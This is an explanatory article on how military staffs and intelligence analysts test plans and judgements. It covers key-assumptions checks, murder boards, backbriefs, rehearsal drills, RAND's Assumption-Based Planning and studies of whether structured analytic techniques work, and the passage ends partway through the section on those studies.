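# Rehearsal Drills and Key-Assumptions Checks in Military and Intelligence Planning

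## What the drills and checks are and when planners use them

Military staffs and intelligence analysts use a few procedures to find mistakes in a plan or judgement before anyone acts on it. In a key-assumptions check, a team lists the premises that its plan or assessment depends on, then asks what supports each one and what would make it false. A murder board is a panel that questions a plan, or the person presenting it, as hard as it can before the real decision or hearing. In a confirmation brief, a subordinate restates an order to the commander right after receiving it. In a backbrief, the subordinate explains how they intend to carry it out. A rehearsal-of-concept drill (ROC drill, also written "rock drill") brings the leaders together around a map or terrain model, and each one states and shows what their unit does at each step.

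Planners need these procedures because they must commit people to action before they know enough. The Center for Army Lessons Learned writes in *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a US Army handbook for junior leaders, that all planning is based on imperfect knowledge and assumptions about the future. A planning assumption is a statement that planners treat as true without proof so that they can continue planning. Many planning assumptions could turn out wrong without much harm, but a key assumption is one that, if wrong, would invalidate the plan or judgement based on it.

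### From mission to operation

The US Army divides planning into seven steps, listed in order on the cover of its 1997 manual *Staff Organization and Operations* (FM 101-5): receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, course of action comparison, course of action approval, and orders production. A "course of action" is one possible way of carrying out the mission.

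A sample mission in the 2015 handbook illustrates the sequence. A brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, must secure a road named Route South Dakota by four in the morning so that humanitarian supplies can move along it. When the headquarters receives the mission, it alerts its staff, works out how much time it has, and sends a short warning order so that the units below it can start to move. The staff then analyses the mission by reading the higher headquarters' order, studying the enemy and the ground, identifying tasks the order implies but does not state, and separating what it knows from what it is assuming. At the end of this step, the commander issues an initial commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation.

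Next the staff works out several ways of securing the road, plays each one through against a likely enemy, and compares them. The commander picks one and the staff writes the order. The brigade's battalions then make their own plans and issue their own orders. After that, the leaders meet to rehearse, and then the operation starts.

In practice, planning is less tidy, because a division headquarters is at several points of the sequence at once. A division usually has more than ten thousand soldiers, and one group in its headquarters controls today's fight, a second prepares the next one, and a third works on what comes after. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026) describes this arrangement using the observations of Army trainers who watch division staffs in exercises. Harrell thinks a properly manned planning cell can go through all the steps in about two days. He also insists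 that planning continues after the first order, with the staff using incoming reports to turn its assumptions "into facts or non-facts".

The assumptions check belongs in mission analysis, when the staff first writes down its assumptions and can still change course easily. A murder board, which is not one of the seven steps, makes most sense after the draft is finished but before the commander approves it, when there is a specific plan to criticize and nobody has committed to it yet. Harrell notices a milder form of the same benefit when one planning cell hands its work to another, because the new team asks questions that the first team no longer asks "after days of admiring the same problem".

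The confirmation brief comes immediately after the order. Backbriefs come while subordinates are still planning, and the Army newsletter chapter *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations* recommends holding them early enough for the commander to clarify the intent before a subordinate has planned much around a misunderstanding. The ROC drill comes last, after the subordinate units have issued their orders, because leaders need a plan to show on the map. The Army formally calls the usual kind of ROC drill a combined arms rehearsal.

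The table uses two more terms. A signpost is an observable sign that an assumption is failing. A branch plan is an alternative prepared in case a stated condition or assumption fails.

| Technique | Who speaks | What is tested | When | What should come out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-assumptions check | The planning or analytic team, preferably with an outsider | Whether the premises are true | During mission analysis and again as information arrives; in intelligence work, before the assessment goes out | A list of key assumptions with signposts, and branch plans for the dangerous ones |
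| Murder board | The panel asks; the presenter answers | Whether the reasoning survives hostile questions | After the draft, before the decision or hearing | Weak points to repair, and a presenter who knows them |
| Confirmation brief | The subordinate leader | Whether he or she has understood the intent, the unit's task and purpose, and its relation to other units' missions | Immediately after the order | Misunderstandings corrected on the spot |
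| Backbrief | The subordinate leader | How he or she intends to do the job, and whether the commander's own concept has problems | While the subordinate is planning | Corrections to either plan |
| ROC drill | Each leader in turn; the intelligence officer speaks for the enemy | Whether the units' actions fit together in time, place and purpose | After subordinates have issued their orders | Agreed coordination and small written changes to the order |

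### Three kinds of fault

These procedures overlap, so a commander who is short of time can skip some of them. Which ones to skip depends on what is wrong with the plan. The earlier example of the brigade on Route South Dakota can illustrate this, with some invented problems added.

Two battalion commanders may read the same order to secure a road and interpret it differently. One takes "secure" to mean holding every junction, while the other takes it to mean sending a patrol every few hours. This is a fault of understanding, in which people have different plans in mind.

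Now suppose they all have the same plan in mind, but the engineers will clear a roadblock at three o'clock and the battalion that needs the gap arrives at two. Each unit can do exactly what the order requires and the operation still stalls, because their actions are not synchronised. Synchronisation is the military term for arranging several units' actions so that they fit together in time, place and purpose.

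A plan can also have a false premise even when everyone understands it and the timings fit. For example, it may assume that a loaded lorry can cross a bridge halfway along the route when the bridge cannot carry the weight.

Confirmation briefs and backbriefs are good at exposing misunderstandings because subordinates have to describe the plan aloud. If a battalion commander plans on patrols when the brigade commander intended something else, the brigade commander hears the mistake. ROC drills are good at finding parts of the plan that don't fit together, because the engineers and the battalion have to stand at the same point on the map and say when they get there. All of these methods can miss a false premise. A subordinate who shares the commander's mistaken belief about a bridge repeats it back correctly, and at the rehearsal somebody moves the convoy's marker across the bridge without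 any trouble. The error is hard to see because the planners all agree. To catch it, they have to rely on the assumptions check and the murder board, which make people ask whether the premise is true.

Planners can also mistake an assumption for a fact. The Center for Army Lessons Learned counts even a statement that people consider true at the time as a fact. Joint doctrine, which covers all the US services, more strictly requires a fact to be information "known to be true". Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War* criticizes this definition for still leaving a great deal to the planner's interpretation, and says that planners confuse facts with assumptions. If a team lists "the bridge is sound" as a fact and then reviews only its assumptions, it will not check whether the bridge is sound.

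A rehearsal may also expose a false premise, more or less by luck. For instance, a commander may ask how long a movement will take and find that the answer assumes a speed no vehicle can reach on that track. But by then it is late to change the plan. The handbook advises that changes after a rehearsal should be refinements, since anything not critical to the operation may confuse subordinates and upset the synchronisation they have just achieved. An unusable bridge calls for a new route, new timings and perhaps a different course of action. The difficulty of making such changes late seems the best reason to check assumptions at the start, even when a rehearsal is certain to follow.

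### Rehearsals, wargames and practice

In both ROC drills and wargames, officers move markers on a map while somebody plays the enemy. In a wargame, the opposing side makes its own choices. Wargames belong to course of action analysis, when the commander can still reject the plan. A ROC drill takes place after the commander has chosen a plan, and the intelligence officer moves the enemy according to the course of action the commander selected during planning. The Center for Army Lessons Learned tells commanders not to "re-war-game" at a rehearsal unless subordinates cannot otherwise understand the plan.

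A smooth rehearsal is evidence that the units can carry out the plan together if the enemy behaves roughly as expected, but very little evidence that the enemy will do so.

Some units deliberately mix wargaming into their rehearsals. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy for visiting brigades at Fort Irwin in California, runs more than 24 combined arms rehearsals a year. *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* (Fawley, 2025) describes how the intelligence officer speaks in the first person as the opposing commander, announces an attack, and judges both sides' losses after each exchange. The participants carry those losses into the next turn. This scoring comes from wargaming, and it probably makes the leaders think harder about whether they will have the strength for the later stages. However, the commander and the operations officer agree beforehand which fights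 to rehearse, such as the fight against enemy scouts or the counterattack, so the intelligence officer can press an attack but cannot choose to go somewhere else.

The distinction matters more when a staff has skipped its wargame. Harrell reports that divisions in exercises often go straight from developing a plan to choosing targets without course of action analysis, or try to fit development and analysis into one meeting. This is the trainers' general impression, and he gives no counts. When divisions do this, the rehearsal may be the first time anyone has tested the plan against an opponent, and by then the battalions have written their own orders based on it.

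Fawley is less concerned about haste. His regiment relies on the rehearsal when orders are incomplete or rushed, and he says a detailed rehearsal can make up for many planning problems. This is plausible when units misunderstand the plan or their parts of it don't fit together, because they can do the missing coordination on the map. It is less plausible when the plan rests on a bad guess about the enemy, because the intelligence officer may act out that guess convincingly.

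A ROC drill also differs from practising a skill until it is automatic. Soldiers practise marking a safe lane through a minefield, or handing over a command post at the end of a shift, so that they can do it tired and in the dark. The Army calls this a battle-drill rehearsal or an SOP (standing operating procedure) rehearsal, and mostly leaves it to platoons, squads and sections. Soldiers can use these skills in later operations, whereas much of what participants settle in a ROC drill applies only to the operation being planned. A ROC drill also does not prove that the soldiers can do what their leaders promise on the map. For example, a company commander may promise to clear a lane in one hour when his company has never cleared one in less than two.

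### How the procedures became doctrine

Military units rehearsed long before there were rules for it, and as late as 1992 the US Army's manuals gave conflicting accounts of the kinds of rehearsal. FM 7-20 (April 1992) listed six "types", while FM 71-123 (September 1992) listed three "levels". *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations* attributes the confusion to mixing up purpose and method. Rehearsing on a sketch and rehearsing on a terrain model, for example, are two ways of doing the same thing, and they give the same result if the unit does them properly.

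In May 1997, FM 101-5 separated types of rehearsal from the methods of carrying them out, which it called "techniques". It defined each type by its purpose and its place on the planning timeline, and listed five: the confirmation brief, the backbrief, the combined arms rehearsal, the support rehearsal (for a single function such as artillery or supply) and the battle-drill or SOP rehearsal. The techniques ranged from a full-dress run with every soldier to a rehearsal over the radio. A confirmation brief is a short conversation, but it fits a definition based on purpose because a subordinate who says the plan aloud is going through it before the event.

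The Army has reorganized its manuals several times since. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), numbered FM 6-0, later covered the planning process. In May 2022 the Army announced a separate planning manual, FM 5-0, and an updated FM 6-0 to bring the key material of three manuals into two, according to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. FM 5-0, the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), replaced six chapters and four appendices of the 2014 manual. Readers who need the exact wording in force should check for a later edition before quoting the 2022 one.

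The joint equivalent is JP 5-0, *Joint Planning*. The Simons Center's *Joint Publication 5-0 updated* lists revisions in 2015, 2017 and December 2020. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* still presents JP 5-0 as the keystone of joint planning but gives no edition date. Viewing the full list of joint publications requires a military access card, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the 2020 text is still current.

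The assumptions check has separate origins in intelligence analysis. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran who admired the people involved, recounts them in his introduction to Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Robert Gates, who ran the agency's analysis from 1982 to 1986, read nearly every in-depth assessment before publication and sent many back for weak support. Standards rose quickly, but Gates gave analysts little guidance on how to build better arguments, and some participants remembered a lot of wasted effort.

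Douglas MacEachin, who held the same post from 1993 to 1996, supplied a method he named linchpin analysis. He chose blunt terms for it because many analysts disliked academic ones. He called the main variables in a question "drivers" and the assumptions about them that held up the argument "linchpins". Analysts had to state their linchpins explicitly. If an analyst expected a government to survive the winter, for example, the loyalty of its army might be a driver, and the belief that the army would stay loyal a linchpin. A linchpin is very nearly a key assumption. MacEachin also wanted analysts to give more attention to warning policymakers when changing circumstances made another outcome more likely, which is now the purpose of signposts.

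MacEachin set up workshops and had the standards taught in a new course, Tradecraft 2000, which nearly all the directorate's managers and analysts attended in 1996 and 1997. The attendance shows that the agency took the idea seriously, but Davis offers no measure of whether its judgements improved. Heuer, a CIA analyst who drew on cognitive psychology, argued that people notice evidence for what they already believe more vividly than evidence against it. He thought that telling them so does little good by itself, and that they need a procedure that makes them set out their assumptions and challenge them.

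## Listing a plan's assumptions and testing them

A rule with an aim similar to Heuer's limits what military planners may assume and requires them to check later whether their assumptions were right.

### What doctrine lets a planner assume

Joint doctrine distinguishes facts from assumptions. Marshall's *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (2011) quotes JP 5-0, the joint planning manual at the time, which counts the verified locations of friendly and enemy forces as facts. An assumption can concern the present or the future. Small Wars Journal quotes JP 5-0 as requiring that an assumption be "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue".

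On Route South Dakota, the staff might assume that the bridge will carry loaded lorries. This assumption is logical if it agrees with the other facts the staff knows, for instance that farmers drive grain trucks over the bridge. It is realistic if somebody has a reason to expect it other than that it would make the plan easier. It is essential if the staff cannot choose a route without it. An assumption that the drivers will be in good spirits is not essential, because the staff would plan the same route either way.

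Army planners use much the same tests. The U.S. Army's *MDMP & Risk*, an article on managing danger to soldiers during the seven-step planning process, describes critical assumptions as necessary and likely to be true.

Testing whether an assumption is realistic can be harder when the plan needs it, because planners don't want to hear that it is unrealistic. NATO's leaders and planners prepared for months for Operation Allied Force, the 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. On the eve of the bombing they still widely assumed that President Slobodan Milosevic would give in after a modest set of air strikes, according to an Air Force colonel quoted in UFMCS's *Red Teaming Handbook*. (UFMCS is the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge plans.) The campaign went on for months. UFMCS repeats doctrine's warning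 that planners should never assume away an enemy's capabilities or credit their own side with unrealistic ones.

Small Wars Journal also advises planners to write facts in the present tense, which helps to separate them from assumptions, and to brief only facts that add something to the discussion. "The United States maintains a status of forces agreement with X" (an agreement on the legal position of American troops in a country) is a fact. If a planner concludes from it that X will let those troops fight from its bases, that statement is in the future tense and belongs on the list of assumptions.

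### Turning assumptions into questions and branch plans

Under joint doctrine, as UFMCS quotes it, a staff should turn its assumptions into facts, or else alter the plan, as quickly as possible. The staff identifies what information would confirm or refute each assumption and requests it from an agency that could get it. If the commander needs the answer for an important decision, he or she can make the question a commander's critical information requirement, one of a short list of questions that matter most to the command. For the bridge, the staff would ask engineers to measure the span and calculate how much weight it can bear. If the convoy's route depends on the answer, the commander should make the question a critical information requirement.

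UFMCS advises staffs to try to resolve all their assumptions before they issue the order, but acknowledges that there may be exceptions. Peacetime planning will have many, because some assumptions can't be confirmed until a crisis comes. For example, a staff planning for a war ten years away may assume that a neighbouring country would open its ports, but nobody can confirm this until the war is close and someone actually asks.

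Planners need a branch plan for any key assumption that is still unconfirmed when the order goes out. The branch needs a trigger, which is an observable event or a time that starts an action in the plan. The brigade might order the convoy to take the longer road by the ford if the engineers have not approved the bridge by midnight. Without that deadline, the staff would probably keep waiting for the approval.

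UFMCS also suggests setting validation points, fixed times during planning when the staff reviews its list of assumptions. The staff removes those that have become facts or proved false. If any proved false, it also asks whether the plan is still feasible or needs a new branch.

Big assumptions often include several smaller ones. A theatre headquarters may assume that a brigade will be available in 30 days. That depends on how long the brigade takes to prepare, load and travel, on the weather at the airfields and ports, and on whether the enemy interferes with them. Listing these smaller assumptions separately makes the plan easier to test, because a transport officer can check the loading time but nobody can really check the 30-day figure as a whole.

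Headquarters also inherit assumptions from above. Joint doctrine lets subordinate commanders treat a higher headquarters' assumption as true unless they have proof against it, though they should challenge it if it looks unrealistic. Many bad assumptions probably go unchallenged at this stage, because a battalion staff has a few hours to write its own order and little to gain from telling the brigade that it has misjudged the enemy.

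### The four-step check

The problem is harder for intelligence analysts, because they often do not know they have assumed anything. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* is a manual of structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for making an analyst's reasoning visible so that others can criticize it. Its key-assumptions check has four steps, which UFMCS also teaches. The earlier example of an analyst who expects a government to survive the winter shows how they work.

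1. The team writes the current judgement where everyone can see it: "The government will survive the winter."
2. It lists every premise that must be true for the judgement to hold, including those that no report has mentioned. The analyst's drafts say that the army will stay loyal and the opposition will stay divided. They also take for granted that food imports will continue and that the president, who is 78, will live until spring.
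3. It challenges each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would remain true under all conditions. The analyst says the army is loyal because the government pays it on time. A colleague asks what happens if the pay stops in January.
4. It cuts the list down to the premises that the judgement cannot do without, and notes what conditions or information would undermine each one. The analyst decides that a loyal army could handle even a united opposition, so that premise goes. The army's loyalty stays, with a note that two months of unpaid wages would put it in doubt.

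UFMCS thinks an analyst or a team can do this in an hour or two. It also gives them questions to ask about the premise: how confident they are in it and why, whether it could have been true in the past but be less so now, and whether and how the judgement would change if it proved wrong.

The most useful of these questions seems to be what explains the confidence. Two analysts may both be 90% sure that the army will stay loyal, one because of recent reports from inside the barracks and the other because it has been loyal for as long as he has had the job. The second analyst would not notice a change until after it had happened.

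Sometimes the question itself contains an assumption. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), written as a companion to the CIA's manual, gives this example of a badly framed question: when China launches rockets into Taiwan, will the Taiwanese government collapse? An analyst who starts by assessing the collapse has accepted the attack without discussing it. The team should therefore write the question on the board along with the judgement. The agency also tells analysts to review the quality of their information periodically, because assumptions and weak judgements can otherwise come to be treated as "fact".

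Heuer and Randolph Pherson, another former CIA officer, later developed the check in a textbook, and Pherson and Sarah Beebe taught it through case studies. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* summarizes Beebe and Pherson's 2015 version, which adds outsiders to the team. The team lists the assumptions on a whiteboard, criticizes them, and sorts them into supported, uncertain and unsupported before refining the list.

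Both changes help analysts find the hidden premises in the second step. People who have followed a country for years take many of the same things for granted, and an outsider may question them. For example, a trade specialist might ask how the government pays for food imports and learn that the money comes from the same shrinking dollar reserve that pays its soldiers. The country analysts could have known both facts without connecting them.

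Sorting the assumptions makes the team state how strong its evidence is. The team should call an assumption "supported" only if somebody can name the evidence for it, and "unsupported" if nobody can offer more than habit or hope. An unsupported assumption may still be true, but if the judgement depends on it, the team should treat it as an open question, ask collectors for information about it, and tell the reader about this dependence.

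### The Washington sniper

Over about three weeks in October 2002, an unknown sniper shot people around Washington, DC, killing ten. The early picture of the culprit was a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. The CIA uses the case to show how a key-assumptions check might have helped the police, breaking that picture into five assumptions and assessing each one. The last column of the table adds what police learned when they arrested John Allen Muhammad and Lee Boyd Malvo on 24 October.

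| Premise | Assessment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The sniper is male | Highly likely, given past serial killers; little risk in not looking for a woman | True of both |
| The sniper acts alone | Highly likely on the same grounds, but not certain | False: there were two |
| The sniper is white | Likely, with less certainty; some risk in ruling out others | False: both were Black |
| The sniper has military training | Possible, but no reason to exclude people without it | True of Muhammad, an Army veteran; Malvo was 17 |
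| The sniper drives a white van | Possible, since a credible witness reported one, but doubtful because the area is full of them | False: they used a blue Chevrolet Caprice |

The assessments of race and the van are good because the police can learn from them how far to trust each premise and what they would lose by acting on it. The assessment of the van is the best of the five. If the police ask the public to watch for white vans, people will report hundreds of unrelated ones, and a witness who sees a blue saloon leave the scene may not bother to call.

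The check did less well on the assumption about acting alone, which it rates "highly likely" and which was wrong. It could keep open the possibility of a pair but could not confirm it. A detective who read the table in the second week would have had little reason to start looking for two people, although he might have paid more attention if a witness mentioned them.

The police did not run this exercise. People who already knew the answer wrote it afterwards, and it is easier to doubt the white van once the police have seized the Caprice. The case is useful for teaching the method but is weak evidence that the method works.

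The first three premises in the table all rest on what earlier serial killers were like, so if this killer was unusual, all three were doubtful.

### How premises combine

A search for a lone white male veteran in a white van succeeds only if every part of the description is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the police had given the five premises probabilities of 95%, 90%, 70%, 50% and 50%. If the premises are independent, meaning that news about one would not change the odds of another, the chance that they all hold is the product:

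0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.50 ≈ 0.15

No single line looks absurd, and yet the whole description has about one chance in seven of being right.

Even when each of a plan's assumptions is likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true can be much lower. If a plan depends on six independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 0.9^6, or about 53%. To be 90% sure of all six, a planner would need to be a little over 98% sure of each.

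Real premises are seldom independent. The chance that two premises both hold equals the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given that the first holds*. If the army's loyalty and the food imports both depend on the government's dollars, then learning that the imports have continued should raise the estimated chance that the army stays loyal.

If six premises each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold can be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on how their failures are related. It is 90% if the failures always occur together. It is 40% if no two ever occur together, because the six 10% risks then add up to a 60% chance that something goes wrong. The 53% figure assumes that the premises are independent.

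An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose half of each premise's 10% risk comes from a shared cause, such as the dollars running out, which has a 5% chance of happening and would make all six premises fail. In the other 95% of cases, the remaining risks are independent, and each premise has about a 0.947 probability of holding. The chance that all six hold is then 0.95 × 0.947⁶, or about 69%.

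So shared causes make it more likely that the whole list holds, but also much more likely that the whole list fails. If the six premises are independent, the chance that all of them fail is one in a million. With the shared cause, it is about one in twenty. This is bad for anyone who planned to rely on one premise if another failed.

Several assumptions on a list can all depend on the same condition, as American commanders found in Iraq in 2003. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who led V Corps, said planners had assumed that some Iraqi institutions and infrastructure would still be there when the troops arrived, with or without the regime. UFMCS quotes his account that all of them stopped working at the same time when the regime lost control.

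The product also doesn't measure how much a plan depends on its premises. If the operation with six independent premises can survive any single failure, its chance of having enough of them is about 89%, which combines the 53% chance that none fails with the 35% chance that exactly one does. Branch plans have a similar effect. If the staff prepares a fallback for each premise and each fallback works half the time, the chance of getting past each premise rises from 90% to 95%, and the chance of getting past all six rises from 53% to 74%. A plan can also fail with every premise intact because someone carries it out badly.

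These figures are easy to abuse, because anyone can make a plan or an argument look hopeless by splitting its premises into ever smaller pieces and giving each one 90%. Planners can avoid this by taking the premises in order, estimating each one's probability assuming the earlier ones held, and checking whether the plan would really stop without it. The estimates will still be guesses, but a rough multiplication is usually enough to show a staff that it has been assuming a long list of premises will probably all hold because each one probably will.

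### Assumption-Based Planning

Planners with a long list of assumptions must decide where to spend effort. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the military, worked on this problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while helping the Army with a planning exercise that looked 30 years ahead. Their method starts with an existing plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes five steps: find the important assumptions, find out which are vulnerable, define signposts, define shaping actions, and define hedging actions.

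Because facts and assumptions are easily confused, Dewar and colleagues do not separate them. They count any assertion about the future that underlies the plan as an assumption, however sure of it people are. Even a statement that looks like a fact, such as "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks," could be wrong, because somebody arrived at the number indirectly. Under this rule, a statement like "the bridge is sound" goes back on the list of assumptions, where somebody may examine it.

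To keep obvious assumptions about things like sunrises and tectonic plates off the list, this method counts an assumption as important only if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. The Army assumed, for example, that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and it had spent a great deal of money and energy preparing to do so. By this test the assumption was not important, because the Army's operations would stay much the same if it fought alone on some occasion. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the whole concept would be in trouble if they were not.

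Dewar's later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls such assumptions "load-bearing". An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could overturn it within the period that the plan covers. An assumption can be load-bearing without being vulnerable, such as the assumption that gravity will continue. A planner should worry most about assumptions that are both. Vulnerability also depends on the length of the period. The assumption about the bridge on Route South Dakota may be safe for the week of the operation but very unsafe over 30 years.

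Finding the assumptions is the hard part. Dewar and colleagues recommend looking for places where the plan makes a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is a more useful statement to examine than "We will produce the highest quality soldiers", because it must rest on some belief about why attacking is better than defending, whereas every army wants good soldiers. They also interview the planners, read their speeches and testimony, and look at the studies that preceded the plan.

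Dewar and colleagues applied this to the Army's draft concept for future warfare and agreed with its writers on a list of 23 assumptions. The writers had stated 15 of them and left eight implicit. Of the published examples, only the implicit ones were arguably important to the concept.

People leave assumptions out for different reasons. The concept's writers had apparently not noticed that they were relying on the United States having at least equal long-range weapons. They had also assumed that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years, a subject an Army staff would understandably be reluctant to discuss. Dewar and colleagues call this second kind of assumption "suppressed" and suggest reviewing such assumptions now and then, in private if necessary.

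After the first two steps, the planners decide what to do about each load-bearing, vulnerable assumption. A signpost is an event or condition that indicates the assumption is weakening. It should be hard to misread and hard for an opponent to fake. In the example of the government in winter, unpaid wages are a better signpost for the army's loyalty than a parade of cheering soldiers, because the government can order a parade.

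Planners take shaping actions to influence whether an assumption holds and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. Dewar gives the example of a man who plans to drive an unreliable car to a restaurant on Friday. He is shaping if he takes the car to a garage, and hedging if he asks a neighbour today whether he could borrow hers. For the bridge, engineers might shape by strengthening the span, and the brigade might hedge by sending bridging equipment forward or loading some supplies on lighter vehicles. Planners may also want an assumption to fail. If they have assumed that no ally will help, they can use diplomacy as a shaping action to try to gain one.

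Hedging takes more thought, because planners have to imagine that the assumption has broken and plan again from there. Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing a plausible world in which the assumption has failed and exploring what the organization would wish it had done. In a pre-mortem, a team applies the same method to the whole plan by imagining that it has failed and explaining why.

Dewar says it is difficult to measure directly whether the method prevents surprises, and he offers cases instead. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback and agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had fully done so, but the company was "not entirely surprised". In a military case, the team found that a proposed doctrine assumed a lasting American lead in long-range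 weapons. The doctrine's writers revised it to address this, but the lead lasted.

These anecdotes come from the method's developer, and the second would look the same if the exercise had been unnecessary. The earlier report acknowledges that nobody can prove a planning method by watching one plan unfold unless there is a competing plan for comparison, so it asks only whether planners find the method useful. The exercise does seem to turn up premises that planners had missed, and Dewar reports one or two in a typical application.

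### Who attends, when, and how many assumptions to keep

The planners must take part, since nobody else knows why they made their choices. At least one outsider should join them, but doesn't have to sit through all the planning. Dewar suggests showing a fresh reader the finished list with the note "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." Readers like to add what the planners forgot, and he says some of the most critical hidden assumptions turn up this way.

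Deference to rank can spoil the session, so UFMCS advises leaders to keep their preferences to themselves at the start and has everyone write down their own ideas before anyone speaks. It also warns against staffing a team of critics with people the organization can easily spare. The staff will find such critics easy to ignore, even if they are right about the plan.

The sources differ slightly on timing. UFMCS finds the key-assumptions check most useful at the beginning of a project, with another look before the team finalizes its judgement. Dewar applies his method to an existing plan, because planning creates new assumptions. For example, a company that responds to a cheaper competitor by building an unusual new factory may come to depend on interest rates staying stable for three years. It makes sense for a military staff to do both, with a quick check during mission analysis and a fuller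 one once there is a draft plan. Successful plans need checking too. Dewar notes that organizations bury the original assumptions in their standard procedures, and eventually nobody can challenge them because everybody accepts them.

UFMCS says there is no rule for how many assumptions a plan should have, but that a great many may mean higher risk. It quotes Anthony Zinni, a retired Marine general: "Many are pointless and some assume away problems." The U.S. Army article likewise recommends a "curated list" of the most important. Dewar and colleagues agree that 2,000 is too many, but they would shorten the list of important assumptions only in extreme circumstances, and preferably after testing for vulnerability, which removes many entries anyway.

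Dewar and colleagues have good reason to want the leader to make or explicitly authorize any cuts to the list of assumptions. A planner who strikes one out has decided, on the leader's behalf, not to worry about it. A staff can satisfy both sides by keeping a full list on file and a short one in the briefing, provided that the commander knows the full list exists and who chose from it.

### Signs of a bad check

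The most common sign of a poor assumptions check is a list of trivial entries. According to the U.S. Army article, staffs very often just write down things that are likely to be true and that they haven't yet found out. A quick way to spot a trivial entry is to suppose it is false. If the staff would still keep the same plan, the entry can be removed. A list taken entirely from the plan's text is also suspicious, because it means nobody found an assumption the planners hadn't already acknowledged.

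Other lists include serious assumptions without stating what happens if they are wrong. A plan may well depend on the assumption that "the local population will remain friendly." If the list doesn't state whether a hostile population would mean adding escorts to the convoy or cancelling the operation, the commander cannot judge how much effort to put into checking that assumption.

A useful entry is short. For the bridge it might read:

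| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The bridge will carry loaded lorries |
| Basis | Farmers drive grain trucks across it; nobody has measured it |
| Rating | Uncertain |
| If false | The convoy cannot use the direct road and will miss four o'clock |
| Signpost | Engineers' report; rising water at the piers |
| Shaping action | Engineers strengthen the span |
| Hedging action | Reconnoitre the ford road tonight |
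| Branch plan and trigger | Take the ford road if the engineers have not approved the bridge by midnight |
| Owner | The brigade engineer |

Staffs most easily forget the last line, which names the assumption's owner, because everyone has just agreed that the bridge matters and assumes that someone else will check it. The owner monitors the signpost, chases the engineers' report, and wakes the commander if the report has not arrived by midnight. The owner must therefore be on duty at that hour, so if the brigade engineer's shift ends at ten, the entry needs another name.

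## What studies show about assumptions checks

Researchers have hardly tested directly what planners and analysts gain from the hour or two that a full assumptions check takes. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found in a RAND review, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, that intelligence agencies strongly promoted structured techniques but had made little effort to find out whether the techniques improved analysis.

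American intelligence agencies expanded their use of these structured techniques after they wrongly judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. According to Coulthart's *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* (2015), a 2004 law reorganizing American intelligence required analysts to use structured techniques. In 2009, Heuer noted that no part of the intelligence community had the authority or the resources to test them systematically.

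### How often analysts use the check

Artner and colleagues read 63 finished intelligence products and looked for signs of structured techniques. Some of the products came from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the U.S. intelligence agencies.

| Sample | Products | Used any structured technique | Built on a key-assumptions check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | 1 |
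| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Random CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 63 | 18 | 1 |

Analysts can run an assumptions check without mentioning it in their paper, so the true number of checks may be higher than the number reported. Artner and colleagues thought unreported use of techniques was unlikely in most of the CIA papers, because almost all of them included notes on how the analysts had designed their research.

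The one paper built on a key-assumptions check followed the procedure closely. It identified four key assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each, it weighed the evidence for and against, noted gaps in the information, worked out what would follow if the assumption was wrong, and looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was. An appendix gave the level of confidence in each assumption, along with dissenting views. The reviewers thought this made for good forward-looking analysis, but doubted that it would suit a senior official who wanted a single forecast.

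Papers that didn't use structured techniques tended to predict one outcome, usually that the present situation or trend would continue, without stating or questioning the assumptions behind that prediction. Papers that used the techniques were clearly better at considering alternatives and, by a smaller margin, at separating assumptions from judgements. The two groups did about equally well on the other official standards.

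This comparison cannot show that the techniques caused the difference. Analysts chose whether to use them, and those who did may have had more time, a better editor or a more open question. All the papers that used the techniques dealt mainly with future developments, where it is natural to discuss several possibilities. Ten of the 18 used alternative scenarios, which almost by definition involve more than one outcome. The reviewers also knew which papers had used a technique when they judged them.

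Artner and colleagues did not examine whether the intelligence papers they reviewed were accurate, so the papers that considered more outcomes may have been wrong as often as the others. Accuracy is hard to score fairly, because simply counting correct predictions rewards analysts who make easy ones. They suggest choosing questions whose answers come out later, such as the properties of a secret weapon that an army later uses in battle. Reviewers could then see whether a technique had helped analysts reach the right answer when most people believed something else.

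### Who uses the techniques, and which have evidence behind them

Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American intelligence agency, and one in three said they never used structured techniques. Analysts often blame a lack of time. Almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts found the techniques too slow, especially for short papers on current events.

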